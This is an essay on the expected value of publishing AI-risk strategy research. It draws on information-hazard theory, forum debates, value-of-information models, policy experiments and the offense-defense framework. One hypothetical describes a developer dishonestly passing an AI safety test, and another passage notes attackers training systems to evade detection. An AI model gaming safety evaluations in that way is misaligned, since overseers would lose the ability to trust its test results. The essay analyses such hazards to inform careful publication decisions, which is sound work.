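# Estimating the expected value of publishing strategy research on AI risk

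## What strategy research is and why publishing it is disputed

Risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that future AI systems, or people using them, will cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction. People who want to lower that risk can work on safer systems, draft laws, fund research, or try to persuade governments and companies to slow down. Strategy research is the study of which of these things deserve priority, who should do them, and in what order.

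Publishing strategy research on AI risk is harder to justify than publishing research in most fields, because it describes plans, weak points and opportunities, and some of its readers may oppose the author's goals. Some researchers think publishing it probably does more harm than good. Others point to published works they think clearly helped.

### Values, strategy, tactics and technical work

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson defined strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal" in *A case for strategy research* (2019), posted on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They were writing for Convergence, an organisation that studies how to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They kept the definition loose because the concept is imprecise and they wanted to match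 how people already used the term. A follow-up post, Convergence Analysis' *four components of strategy research*, describes a strategy as a set of specific interventions, coordinated and sequenced to reach such a goal.

The goal comes from values research, which is roughly ethics. Someone who cares most about the long-term future may choose to minimise existential risk, while someone who cares about people and animals alive today may choose to minimise the suffering of farm animals. Strategy research takes the goal as given and looks for the best plan. The article's example is how to divide resources among existential risks, given their size and how soon they might arrive. Tactics research addresses one part of the plan. If the plan includes reducing competition around human-level AI, a tactical question is how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments on AI development.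 According to the article, strategy shades gradually into tactics, and some questions fall in between.

This scheme has no separate class for technical AI safety, which is work on the systems themselves, such as how to train a model so that it does not deceive the people overseeing it. A strategist would ask how much of the available talent should go to that problem, and whether a solution would help if the leading developer declined to use it.

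Much strategy work also depends on facts about the world, such as when human-level AI is likely to arrive. Rozendal and colleagues call the search for such facts informing research, and they prefer a broad definition of strategy research that includes this work whenever someone does it to settle a strategic question. Under that definition, publishing a forecast of AI progress written to help people choose among plans raises the same issues as publishing the plans.

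Their case for more of this work rests on how little the field knew. Strategic clarity, in their terms, means knowing who the relevant actors are, what actions are available, how the future might develop from those actions, which sequences of actions are good, how to rank the plans, and that nothing important has been missed. In 2019 they thought the field had only a basic understanding of each. They expected this to change as the field matured, and the most valuable questions to shift from strategy towards tactics. They also conceded that the argument is weaker if a dangerous event is close, because strategic insights need time to build on each other before anyone can use them.

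They then recommended that researchers share their strategic ideas in write-ups and blog posts, including provisional ideas that would not meet academic standards, so that others can improve on them. They made one exception, for ideas that pose information hazards.

### How the work can do harm

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorted these hazards in several ways, including by what passes from the source to the recipient. Three of the types in that classification come up repeatedly in arguments about strategy research.

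- A data hazard lies in specific data. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is one of Bostrom's examples, and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is another.
- An idea hazard needs no such detail. The bare idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer requires. Merely showing that something is possible can have a similar effect.
- An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to an idea or data that are already public. An adversary faces a huge search among possible ways of doing harm. If defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, he learns that viruses are a promising place to look.

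Strategy papers usually present general ideas about what matters and rank them by importance. They seldom contain anything like a pathogen's sequence, so idea and attention hazards are more likely to be the problem. Because drawing attention to information that is already public can create an attention hazard, an author cannot show that a paper is safe to publish just by checking that everything in it has appeared before.

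Rozendal and colleagues list information hazards as one of three ways strategy research might do harm. Mapping existential risks may turn up new ones, and sharing them could inspire malicious or careless people. Someone whose goals conflict with a published plan could also read it and try to frustrate it. Rozendal and colleagues generally advise against publicly identifying such conflicts unless the other party certainly knows about the plan already.

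They call another kind of harm strategic confusion. Poorly executed or poorly explained research can mislead important actors, and a lot of bad research makes good research harder to find. Research that overstates uncertainty may hold back careful actors while less careful ones take the lead. Bostrom's definition of information hazards excludes harm from false information, so an estimate that counts only information hazards will miss most of this harm.

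The remaining harm they list is waste, since money and talent that go into a useless project could have gone elsewhere. They think it very likely that a number of projects are wasteful in this sense.

Despite these harms, they argue that strategy research is less likely than tactical advice or direct action to cause harm directly. Its recommendations are general and imprecise, and therefore less likely to be wrong. They are also several steps away from implementation, which leaves time for someone to notice a mistake. Strategy research can also correct itself, since one of its questions is whether to keep doing it.

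This claim seems right about mistakes. If a paper recommends a bad plan, a funder, an official and a project manager may all have to go along with it before anything happens, and any of them can object. The claim is much less reassuring about information hazards, where the content is true and the person acting on it does not share the author's goal. In that case, the intermediate steps give the author no chance to put things right. Generality does not help much either, because an idea hazard can cause harm without detail. The paper that makes this claim lists it among the points that need further investigation.

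One commenter under the article argued that attention hazards are where strategy research has the most potential to raise risks instead of lowering them, and found it confusing that anyone would suggest doing more of it publicly. The commenter declined to go into detail, saying that a detailed discussion did not belong in public. That is consistent with the argument, but it leaves outsiders with little to assess. People who worry about hazards will tend to withhold their best examples, while people who favour openness can publish theirs, so the public debate probably understates the case for concern by some unknown amount.

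Bostrom's own position was tentative. He catalogued the ways information can do harm without trying to say how common or serious those harms are, or how they compare with the benefits. He allowed that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, though he added that one likes to believe the opposite. He also warned that secrecy can backfire. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable, and a censored book often gains readers. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

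### The exchange under the article

The dispute was sharpest in a few short comments, which began when a reader of the article reported hearing that people at places such as OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, did a fair amount of AI strategy research in private documents. The reader wondered whether outsiders should try to join those discussions, press for them to become public, or start a public discussion of their own. The last option seemed best to the reader, if hazards and resources allowed it, because different settings produce different biases and having a variety of them helps prevent blind spots.

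Rozendal agreed. He thought some information hazards were serious but manageable, since people could send hazardous material through a network for sharing drafts. He expected public discussion to bring a wider range of feedback, teach outsiders enough to contribute later, and make it easier for people without connections to take part. He believed that more strategy research should be public than private, but said that his understanding of information hazards was limited and that this belief might change drastically.

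A second commenter thought that public strategy work probably had negative expected value, because good work would pose information hazards and bad work would create confusion. The commenter concluded that prudent funders would not want to pay for a parallel public discussion.

If both halves of that argument hold without exception, nothing is left to publish. Rozendal disputed the first half. He called it a very strong claim that good strategy research always carries information hazards, since the subject is broader than how to deal with other agents. He cited two public works that he considered good and positive in expected value. Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services instead of a single agent. The paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* examines what goes wrong when any one of several well-meaning people can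 act alone. Rozendal also asked which types of hazard the commenter had in mind, such as informing hostile actors or attracting bad publicity.

The commenter answered that it depended on the meaning of "public". They argued that a public research process could not be good without running into hazards, but that a non-public process could still produce good public results, such as Drexler's report, which did not come out of public discussion. Their ideal was several semi-independent teams, separate enough to explore different questions but in enough contact to learn from one another and coordinate.

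This answer narrows the original argument, which did not mention process and applied to a finished paper as much as to an open forum thread. If a private process can yield a good public result, some good strategy research must be safe to publish, and the remaining disagreement is about how often that happens and how well private review can identify the safe cases. Rozendal also asserted that his two examples had positive expected value without showing it. Another commenter reasoned that if people could discuss *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on advanced AI, in public, they could discuss the non-hazardous parts of strategy too. That shows that public discussion is possible, but not whether it has done any good.

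### Expected value and the counterfactual

Both sides of the exchange spoke of expected value without saying how they would calculate it. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For instance, a one-in-ten chance of a benefit worth 50 units has an expected value of 5 units.

Publishing needs a comparison as well, because the world does not stand still if the author keeps quiet. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the publication. Someone else may print the same idea next year. A government may reach the same conclusion through its own staff. The expected value of publishing is therefore a difference between two sums:

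(sum of probability × value over the outcomes if the author publishes) − (sum of probability × value over the outcomes if the author withholds)

A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter to estimate what would happen without the paper. Suppose that after publication there is a 10% chance of a better funding decision, worth 50 units, and a 2% chance that a reckless group acts on the paper's central idea, doing 200 units of harm. These figures alone give an expected gain of 5 minus 4, or 1 unit. Now suppose that without the paper, the better decision would still have had a 9% chance, because the funder was already close to it, and the reckless act a 1% chance. The paper then raises each probability by only one percentage point, which adds 0.5 units of expected benefit and 2 units of expected harm, for a net loss of 1.5 units.

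The result would reverse if the reckless group was going to find the idea anyway, because the paper would then cause almost no additional harm, and half a unit of benefit would be enough to justify publishing it. A common mistake is to apply this counterfactual only to the harms, excusing them because "it would have come out anyway" while claiming the benefits in full.

There is also no neutral default. In another thread under the 2019 article, one commenter held that large changes to a complex system should be presumed harmful until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. A second replied that if people really are clueless about consequences, they are as clueless about inaction as about action. The first answered that one needs a model of the system that is at least somewhat predictive. The second commenter's point seems correct for publishing, because withholding a paper also has consequences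 that belong in the calculation. But the first commenter's demand for a model is also fair, and it is hard to meet. Rozendal and colleagues note that the expected value of a strategy project is difficult to assess even after the project is complete, because consequences are so hard to trace back to a particular piece of research.

The value of publishing a piece of strategy research is its expected good minus its expected harm, counting only effects that would not have happened anyway. The probabilities in any estimate of this value will be judgements, some much better supported than others.

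## How published research improves decisions

Published strategy research does good when someone reads it and makes a better choice than they otherwise would have. The value of information is the expected size of that improvement. An invented example shows how to calculate it.

### What a report is worth to one funder

A funder can pay for one of two programmes to reduce AI risk. Programme A will produce 10 units of benefit for certain. Programme B will produce 30 units if its central assumption is true and nothing if it is false, and the funder gives the assumption a 20% chance. The expected value of B is 0.2 × 30 = 6 units, so the funder backs A and gets 10.

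Suppose the funder could find out for certain whether B would work before choosing. It would back B and get 30 units if B would work, which has a 20% chance, and otherwise back A and get 10. Its expected value would be 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 units. Perfect information is therefore worth 14 − 10 = 4 units, and no report on this question can be worth more than that to this funder.

Real reports contain mistakes. Suppose a researcher studies B's assumption and reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time, whether the assumption is true or false. The possible combinations have these probabilities:

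| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| B would work | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| B would fail | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.68 |

After a favourable report, the chance that B would work is 0.16 ÷ 0.32, or 50%. B's expected value is then 15 units, so the funder switches to it. After an unfavourable report, the chance is 0.04 ÷ 0.68, or about 6%, and the funder stays with A. The funder's expected value with the report is 0.32 × 15 + 0.68 × 10 = 11.6 units, compared with 10 without it, so the report is worth 1.6 units. Because of the report's 20% error rate, this is less than half the value of perfect information.

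Finally, the funder may never read the report. If there is a 25% chance that it reads and acts on the report, and it backs A otherwise, the expected benefit is 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 units.

The same steps work for other error rates. If *r* is the probability that the report is right, the report is worth 12*r* − 8 units to a funder who follows it, which falls to zero when *r* is two-thirds. A funder who knows that a report is less reliable than that will back A whatever the researcher concludes, so a report can be clearly better than a coin toss and still be worth nothing. A funder who mistakes a 60% reliable report for an 80% reliable one loses 0.8 units on average by following it, a small instance of what Rozendal and colleagues called strategic confusion.

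### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

If the funder judges the report's reliability correctly, it cannot expect to lose by reading it. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this claim in a three-page note in 1967. His proof compares two ways of choosing:

- Choosing after reading: for each possible report, take the value of the best programme given that report, multiply it by the probability of the report, and add up the results.
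- Choosing before reading: for each programme, multiply its value given each possible report by the probability of that report and add up the results, then take the programme with the highest total.

Reading a report before choosing a programme cannot lower the expected value of the choice, because the reader can still pick the programme they would have picked without it. Leonard Savage, whose decision theory Good used, had already made this point: "the person is free to ignore the observation." Reading first also lets someone pick a different programme for each possible conclusion, which raises the expected value unless the same programme is best whatever the report concludes. In the example, the expected value is 11.6 units if the funder reads first and 10 if the funder chooses first.

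Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an argument closely related to this idea in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and notes that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note. Both were trying to explain why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence, when a probability based on less evidence can still summarize that evidence correctly.

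The theorem is about expectations, so a decision can still turn out badly. In the example, half of the favourable reports lead the funder to give up a certain 10 units for a programme that fails. The theorem also depends on some strong assumptions, which Wheeler sets out in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. The decision-maker must be certain to choose the option with the highest expected value when the time comes, must keep the same preferences, and must revise beliefs according to the rules of probability. Wheeler argues that the principle can fail even for a lone decision-maker whose beliefs are ranges of probability, such as "somewhere between 10% and 90%", instead of single numbers. Many people's beliefs about advanced AI are probably of this kind.

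### Why it can hurt when several people read it

Each reader of a published report may respond to what other readers are likely to do with it. Someone who ignores the report can still be harmed by how others act on it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed a possible consequence of this in a model of people trading claims on a future harvest.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes traders who do not know which of two states of the world will occur. A trader who privately learns the answer can sell claims that are about to become worthless and buy claims that will pay. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, this raises the trader's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, and the gain comes entirely from the other traders. If everyone learns the answer, prices adjust at once and expected utility stays at 9.54.

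Public information can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose one farmer's land yields 100 sacks of corn in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, another's does the opposite, and wet and dry years are equally likely. If the farmers agree to share their harvests, each gets 50 sacks for certain. But if a forecaster announces the weather before they agree, the farmer expecting a harvest no longer has a reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore faces even odds of 100 sacks or none. The average is still 50, but people who dislike risk would prefer the certainty. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of such people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading.

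He added that the result changes when people can alter what they produce. Farmers who know the weather can plant the right crop, and the larger harvest may be worth more than the lost insurance. Strategy research has both effects. It can direct money and talent to more useful work, much as a weather forecast helps farmers choose a crop. But as long as developers do not know which of them will build advanced AI first, they have a reason to agree to share the gains, and a convincing forecast of the winner would weaken that reason.

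An example from game theory shows how knowledge can destroy cooperation. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne with two equally likely states of the world. Player 1 can cooperate or play safe, and always gets 1 unit by playing safe. Player 2 can cooperate or try one of two tricks, each of which works in only one state. If both cooperate, each gets 2 units. If Player 2 tries a trick while Player 1 cooperates, Player 1 gets nothing, and Player 2 gets 3 units if the trick works and nothing otherwise.

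When neither player knows the state, a trick gives Player 2 an average of only 1.5 units, so both cooperate and get 2. When Player 2 knows the state, the right trick gives 3, so Player 2 prefers it to cooperating. Player 1 foresees this and plays safe, which gives Player 1 1 unit and Player 2 at most 1.5. Telling Player 1 the state as well would not help, because Player 2 would still prefer the trick. Publishing an accurate report free to both players would therefore make both worse off.

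*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) gives examples of other games in which information helps both players, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the other player, or hurts both. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) points to games in which moving first is an advantage. In these games, the second player does worse by seeing the first move, because the first player can then count on the second to give way.

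The effect also appears with real people. In *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, Jamison and Karlan ran an experimental auction in which bidders earned more when they did not know how much the others valued the item than when they all knew. When bidders know that they value an item equally, they tend to bid the price up until the profit is gone.

These results show that a true and well-understood publication can have negative value, but not that this is common. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) identified a class of situations in which more information benefits everyone. Roughly, one outcome has to be best for all the players. Researchers and funders who want the same thing may come close to meeting that condition. It is much less likely to hold for rival companies or governments, which formal models of AI races represent as competitors.

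### What publication adds to a private report

The researcher in the funding example could have emailed the report to the funder and produced the same 1.6 units of value. Publishing the report is worth any additional risk only if it produces more value than emailing it would.

Published research can reach readers the author did not know about. If ten funders faced the same choice, and each had only a 5% chance of finding the report and acting on it, the expected benefit would be 10 × 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.8 units, where 1.6 units is the benefit of one funder acting on it. That is twice the expected benefit of reaching one funder who has a 25% chance of acting on it. The same applies to officials and company boards with similar decisions.

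The other benefits came up in an argument on LessWrong about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, usually human level. One commenter, who thought about such forecasts a great deal, defended keeping some of the reasoning private. If a forecaster expects human-level AI soon because two existing technologies would fit together neatly, publishing that reason makes it more likely that someone will combine them. The commenter compared this to openly discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible before anyone had built one.

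The same commenter acknowledged that a forecaster who stayed silent would not find out if other people had already tried to combine the two technologies and failed. Private discussion could catch some of these mistakes, and the commenter doubted that public discussion would catch many more.

A second commenter thought it would, and was generally sceptical of reasoning that nobody had written down and exposed to public scrutiny. If safety researchers had the wrong timelines, they would do less relevant research. In the funding example, outside criticism that raised a report's reliability from 80% to 85% would raise its value to a funder who follows it from 1.6 to 2.2 units. If critics only showed that a report thought to be 80% reliable was 60% reliable, they would save the funder from an expected loss of 0.8 units.

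Published research does not always attract useful criticism, however. In the discussion of Rozendal and colleagues' article, a researcher who had posted strategic ideas publicly reported little engagement from people who worked on strategy professionally. An author who already has several well-informed private reviewers may also gain little from an open forum.

The second commenter also thought that secrecy wasted effort, because people across the field were each working out the same arguments and trying to understand why others held their views and whom to trust. A good public forecast would spare them much of this work. But some duplication is useful, because two people who reach the same conclusion independently provide a check on each other. If everyone starts from the same published forecast, they may all repeat its mistakes.

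Publication can also create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose two funders would each support an expensive programme only if the other did too. Private memos could convince both that the programme was worthwhile but leave each unsure whether the other had seen the evidence. A public report removes that doubt if each expects the other to have read it. This benefit is probably the hardest to reproduce by circulating research privately, at least when the people who need to coordinate do not already know one another. However, Bassan, Gossner and Zamir found that public information can do harm even in some coordination games.

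The second commenter's last concern was credibility. If a field's main arguments are private, outside observers, including other AI researchers, have little reason to take it seriously and cannot easily join it. Rozendal had made a similar point about teaching outsiders enough to contribute. New researchers could eventually matter more than any single funding decision, but they take time to train, so this benefit shrinks if dangerous AI is close.

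As a compromise, the second commenter suggested that forecasters publish their probabilities and say roughly how much these depend on technical views they would not share. They could explain the rest of their reasoning, such as arguments from how long comparable developments had taken. Other people could then plan around the forecast without learning the most sensitive reasons for it, but the forecast would be harder to criticise because nobody could check those reasons.

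A conclusion can reveal information even without the reasoning behind it. The first commenter gave the example of the American Space Shuttle, whose official justification, that it would save money, did not make sense. By the commenter's account, Soviet planners assumed it had a secret use and built a copy to be ready. If such a use had existed, they might have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they did not.

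A third commenter defended openness more broadly, arguing that people with better beliefs about AI strategy would make fewer stupid decisions. Someone replied that this presumption in favor of openness would sound just as sensible for almost any subject, and that a researcher with specific reasons to think a topic dangerous might be unable to reveal them. The third commenter answered that the researcher could still use historical or hypothetical cases, or let someone both sides trusted examine the reasons.

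That seems a fair answer for many cases, although it depends on finding such a person. The argument supports publishing the forecast more strongly than publishing every technical reason behind it, because most of the coordination benefit comes from the forecast, while the danger the first commenter described comes from the technical reasons. Neither side measured any of these effects. The second commenter offered a precedent, saying it had clearly been right to publish early arguments about AI systems that improve themselves, despite the risk of giving developers ideas, but that was also a judgement about consequences nobody had estimated.

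### Whether policymakers act on research

The funding example assumed a 25% chance that the funder would read and act on the report. Evidence about this number is scarce, but economists have tested whether research changes what politicians do.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran an experiment with the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities who were attending a convention in 2016. They randomly invited 881 of the mayors to a 45-minute session on research about reminder letters to taxpayers, which earlier trials had shown to increase tax payments. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they were sending reminders. They reached 81% of the municipalities.

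Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session. In the group without invitations, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality used reminders. Attending raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3), so the data are compatible with an effect from roughly zero to 21 points. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that research can change policy than of how often it does.

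The result is more credible because tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to flatter the researchers, gave almost the same answers. The session also had no effect on the use of electronic purchasing, an unrelated practice. This suggests that the session did not simply make municipalities more inclined to report reforms.

The effect of being invited may be more relevant than the effect of attending when estimating a publication's value. If 38% of the invited mayors attended and attendance raised adoption by 10 points, an invitation raised adoption by about 4 points. Replacing the 25% chance of changing the funder's decision with 4% would reduce the example report's value from 0.4 units to about 0.06. The comparison is loose, but an author who assumes 25% should have a specific reason, such as a funder who asked for the work.

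In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues let 764 municipal officials give up lottery tickets to learn the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials were willing to pay the equivalent of about $36. After seeing a result, they typically moved their estimates part of the way towards it, although about a quarter did not change theirs. The researchers found no sign that officials on average favoured results that confirmed what they already believed.

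The officials were less good at telling strong evidence from weak. One study from Colombia had a sample about 11 times as large as that of a study from Jamaica. Under simple assumptions, the officials should have given the Colombian study about 11 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs, but they gave it less than twice as much. If readers of strategy research behave similarly, a weak report will change their beliefs nearly as much as a strong one, which makes harm from bad work more likely.

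The reminder letters were an easy case because they were cheap, simple and not very controversial, and the mayors already wanted more tax revenue. The session took place at a convention run by an organisation the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well. They also measured only whether municipalities adopted the letters, because the administrative data did not show whether more people paid their taxes.

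Nobody has run comparable trials of the main proposals for reducing AI risk. Even if an experiment showed that officials adopted the recommendations of strategy papers, it would not show that the recommendations were good. Deciding whether to halt the training of a powerful AI system also involves commercial losses and national security, and the people deciding may not share the author's goal.

An experiment on hundreds of local governments also estimates only an average effect. If most of a strategy paper's value comes from a small chance of influencing one government or company at a critical moment, the average is a poor guide to that chance, and such moments will be too rare to measure it directly. Individual histories, such as the funding that followed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, involve decisions more like these, but they have no control group.

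## Informing people who would cause harm

A report that helps a funder reduce risk may also help someone who wants to cause harm. To estimate the value of publishing it, the author has to compare what each would gain.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a framework for assessing whether publishing research that someone could misuse makes harm from misuse more or less likely overall. It adapts the idea of the offence-defence balance from international relations, where the term means the relative ease of attacking and defending. The paper is about technical AI research, and Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after a dispute over the language model GPT-2 in which people had borrowed many arguments from computer security.

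The framework leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing. It also leaves out indirect harms such as unemployment and military instability.

### What attackers and defenders gain

Publication makes no difference to attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves or by learning it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the chance that another researcher would publish it, because they want researchers to ask what policy the whole field should follow.

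Publication also does little for attackers unless they find the research, understand it and can apply it. Whether they find and understand it depends partly on how the author presents it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and further expertise. Research on defences can help attackers too, since someone who knows how a detection system works may be able to avoid it.

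The attackers who gain most are therefore capable enough to use a finding but not capable enough to make it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Some invented figures show why it lies in the middle:

| Attacker's capability | Chance of being able to use the finding | Chance of having it anyway | Chance that publication makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 0% | 5% |
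| Medium | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| High | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |

The last column multiplies the chance that the attacker can use the finding by the chance that they would not otherwise have had it.

Which attackers benefit from a publication depends on the finding. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, publishing it helps even very capable attackers. If a finding is very easy to use, like ready-made code for breaking into a computer, publishing it helps people with almost no skill. Withholding a published paper's code mainly hinders less capable attackers, because more capable ones can rebuild the code from the paper.

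Defenders also gain little from a finding they already had or cannot use. A warning is redundant if a technology has only one obvious misuse, because defenders will have thought of it.

Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people or organisations will work on a solution after publication, and whether an effective one exists. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the whole system works. Some attacks are easy to detect, and others would overwhelm any defence. Finally, a solution has to reach the people who need it. The owner of a website can change its code for everyone at once, but replacing locks or changing people's habits requires many people to act.

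Each of these effects, good or bad, matters more when an attack could do more harm. Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend comparing several forms of release, because publishing a general insight helps different people than publishing a working tool does.

### Why software flaws are a favourable case

The framework helps explain why people who find flaws in software often publish them. The company responsible can usually write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it at little cost. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, because this is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. These facts make a reasonable case for publishing a flaw once the company has had time to prepare a patch.

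In other fields, defenders are less able to make use of what is published. In 2003, a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He said there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks building by building. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case. A centrifuge design published in the 1960s would have helped a country make a bomb without helping its neighbours build better bunkers.

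Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that publishing AI research favours defenders as much as publishing software flaws does. AI can imitate people, so attackers can use it to exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Automatic detection might help, but it could require surveillance of calls and flag innocent conversations. Attackers can also train their systems to evade it. Some defenders are large technology companies with many AI researchers of their own, and they may need the publication less than the attackers do.

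One paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. This conclusion is based on reasoning about the field, without a count of cases. The paper's account of software dates from 2020 and would change if attackers became much faster at exploiting flaws than companies were at patching them.

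### Ideas, priorities and plans

Strategy research rarely contains instructions, so the framework applies mostly to its idea hazards, its attention hazards and the plans it reveals.

Suppose a paper shows that developers could easily pass a certain kind of safety test dishonestly. A leading developer that runs the test every month has probably noticed this already, and a group with no AI system cannot use the information. The paper is more likely to enable harm by a smaller developer facing its first test, which could use the information and may not already have it. That developer need not be malicious, since Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework also applies to people who use research carelessly.

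The defence depends on who controls the test. If one regulator does, the author can warn it privately and publish after it has changed the test, as researchers often do with software flaws. If twenty governments have written the test into law, a remedy could take years, and the author may have nobody to warn who could fix it. Many of the weaknesses that strategists study lie in laws and institutions, so slow remedies are probably more common.

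A ranking of known dangers can create an attention hazard even if an attacker already knows about every item on it. The author therefore has to consider both what the attacker would have known and what they would have chosen without the ranking.

Published plans can also help opponents, including lawful ones such as a company lobbying against a proposed rule. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasted open software with military secrets. Outsiders can improve a program by finding errors in its code, but an army has little to gain by publishing the locations of its land mines. A campaign's list of officials it hopes to persuade is more like the land mine locations, because opponents would have trouble working it out and could use it immediately. A proposed treaty on AI is more like the software, because governments cannot join without knowing the terms and critics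 may find mistakes in them.

### Open strategy and secret technical detail

A post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum proposed discussing strategy in public and keeping dangerous technical knowledge secret. Its reasoning was that nobody can prevent a risk they do not know about, so planners need a full list of risks, while an attacker needs the technical knowledge for only one. Public discussion can also raise money and let people compare risks that secretive groups would otherwise study separately.

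The author thought that general ideas would usually give bad actors little help. If a layperson can think of a danger in a day, specialists probably find it obvious. The author also suggested that so much dangerous information was already public that a little more would hardly matter.

A commenter who worked on biological risks disagreed, arguing that realising something could be misused may be harder than any of the steps that follow. If so, most of the danger comes from the general idea. The commenter also objected to the comparison with specialists. A government laboratory would have found such an idea without help, but a typical criminal or terrorist is not especially clever and might get it from a public discussion.

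The same commenter thought that telling a few people privately would bring most of the benefit. In biology, the academics, officials and organisations who can do something about a risk are usually few and easy to identify. If telling them privately does not work, publishing later is still an option, but it cannot be undone.

Another commenter denied that the world was already saturated with dangerous information. Past programmes had struggled to make usable biological weapons even after obtaining a suitable pathogen, so attackers still had much to learn. Such programmes also seemed rare, and the commenter worried that public discussion might persuade another violent group to start one.

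These objections seem strong enough to reject the rule as a general policy. Even if planners need a full list of risks, that alone does not justify giving it to everyone. An attacker who needs only one method may benefit from a long list to choose from, especially one that ranks the most serious risks first.

But the case for private warnings is weaker for AI than for biology. The people who would have to act on a strategy for AI may include legislators, company boards and voters in several countries, and nobody can brief them all in confidence. The effects of staying silent can also be hard to reverse. One commenter gave the example of the programming language C. An early public warning might have led its designers to make it more secure, but changing it became much harder once people had written a great deal of software in it. Laws and company structures for AI could become similarly hard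 to change.

One commenter acknowledged that discussing superintelligent AI in public might advertise it as a means of global domination. The commenter still thought a world without such discussion would probably be worse, because few people would have worked on making AI safe. That may well be right, but it is a reason to have had the discussion at all, and it helps little in deciding whether to publish the next idea.

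### A warning that reached al-Qaeda

Some evidence suggests that a general warning can interest an adversary. In autumn 2001, Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years* (Cullison and Higgins, 31 December 2001) reported that one held hundreds of documents and videos dating from 1997 to 2001.

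One document was a memo to Atef dated 15 April 1999. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, a summary of the *Journal*'s report, described it as apparently by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later Osama bin Laden's deputy. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reprints a long extract from Cullison's 2004 *Atlantic* article, which quotes the memo. Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that these weapons were extremely dangerous, yet al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this, in his account, by warning again and again how easy it was to make them from ordinary supplies.

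He did not say whom he meant by the "enemy". The Combating Terrorism Center's article suggests he meant William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who had held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. In WNYC's *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002), a producer of the news programme *60 Minutes* said that the "enemy" was himself and the other reporters who covered bioterrorism.

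The memo does not prove that al-Qaeda would have ignored biological weapons without these warnings. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* mentions frustration with a stalled nuclear programme as another possible motive. Harmouch (2025) reports in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan during the 1990s.

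The most likely explanation is that al-Qaeda already wanted weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, and the warnings led it to a kind that sounded cheap and easy. If so, the warnings had this effect without giving any technical detail, so the rule of publishing strategy and keeping technique secret would have allowed them.

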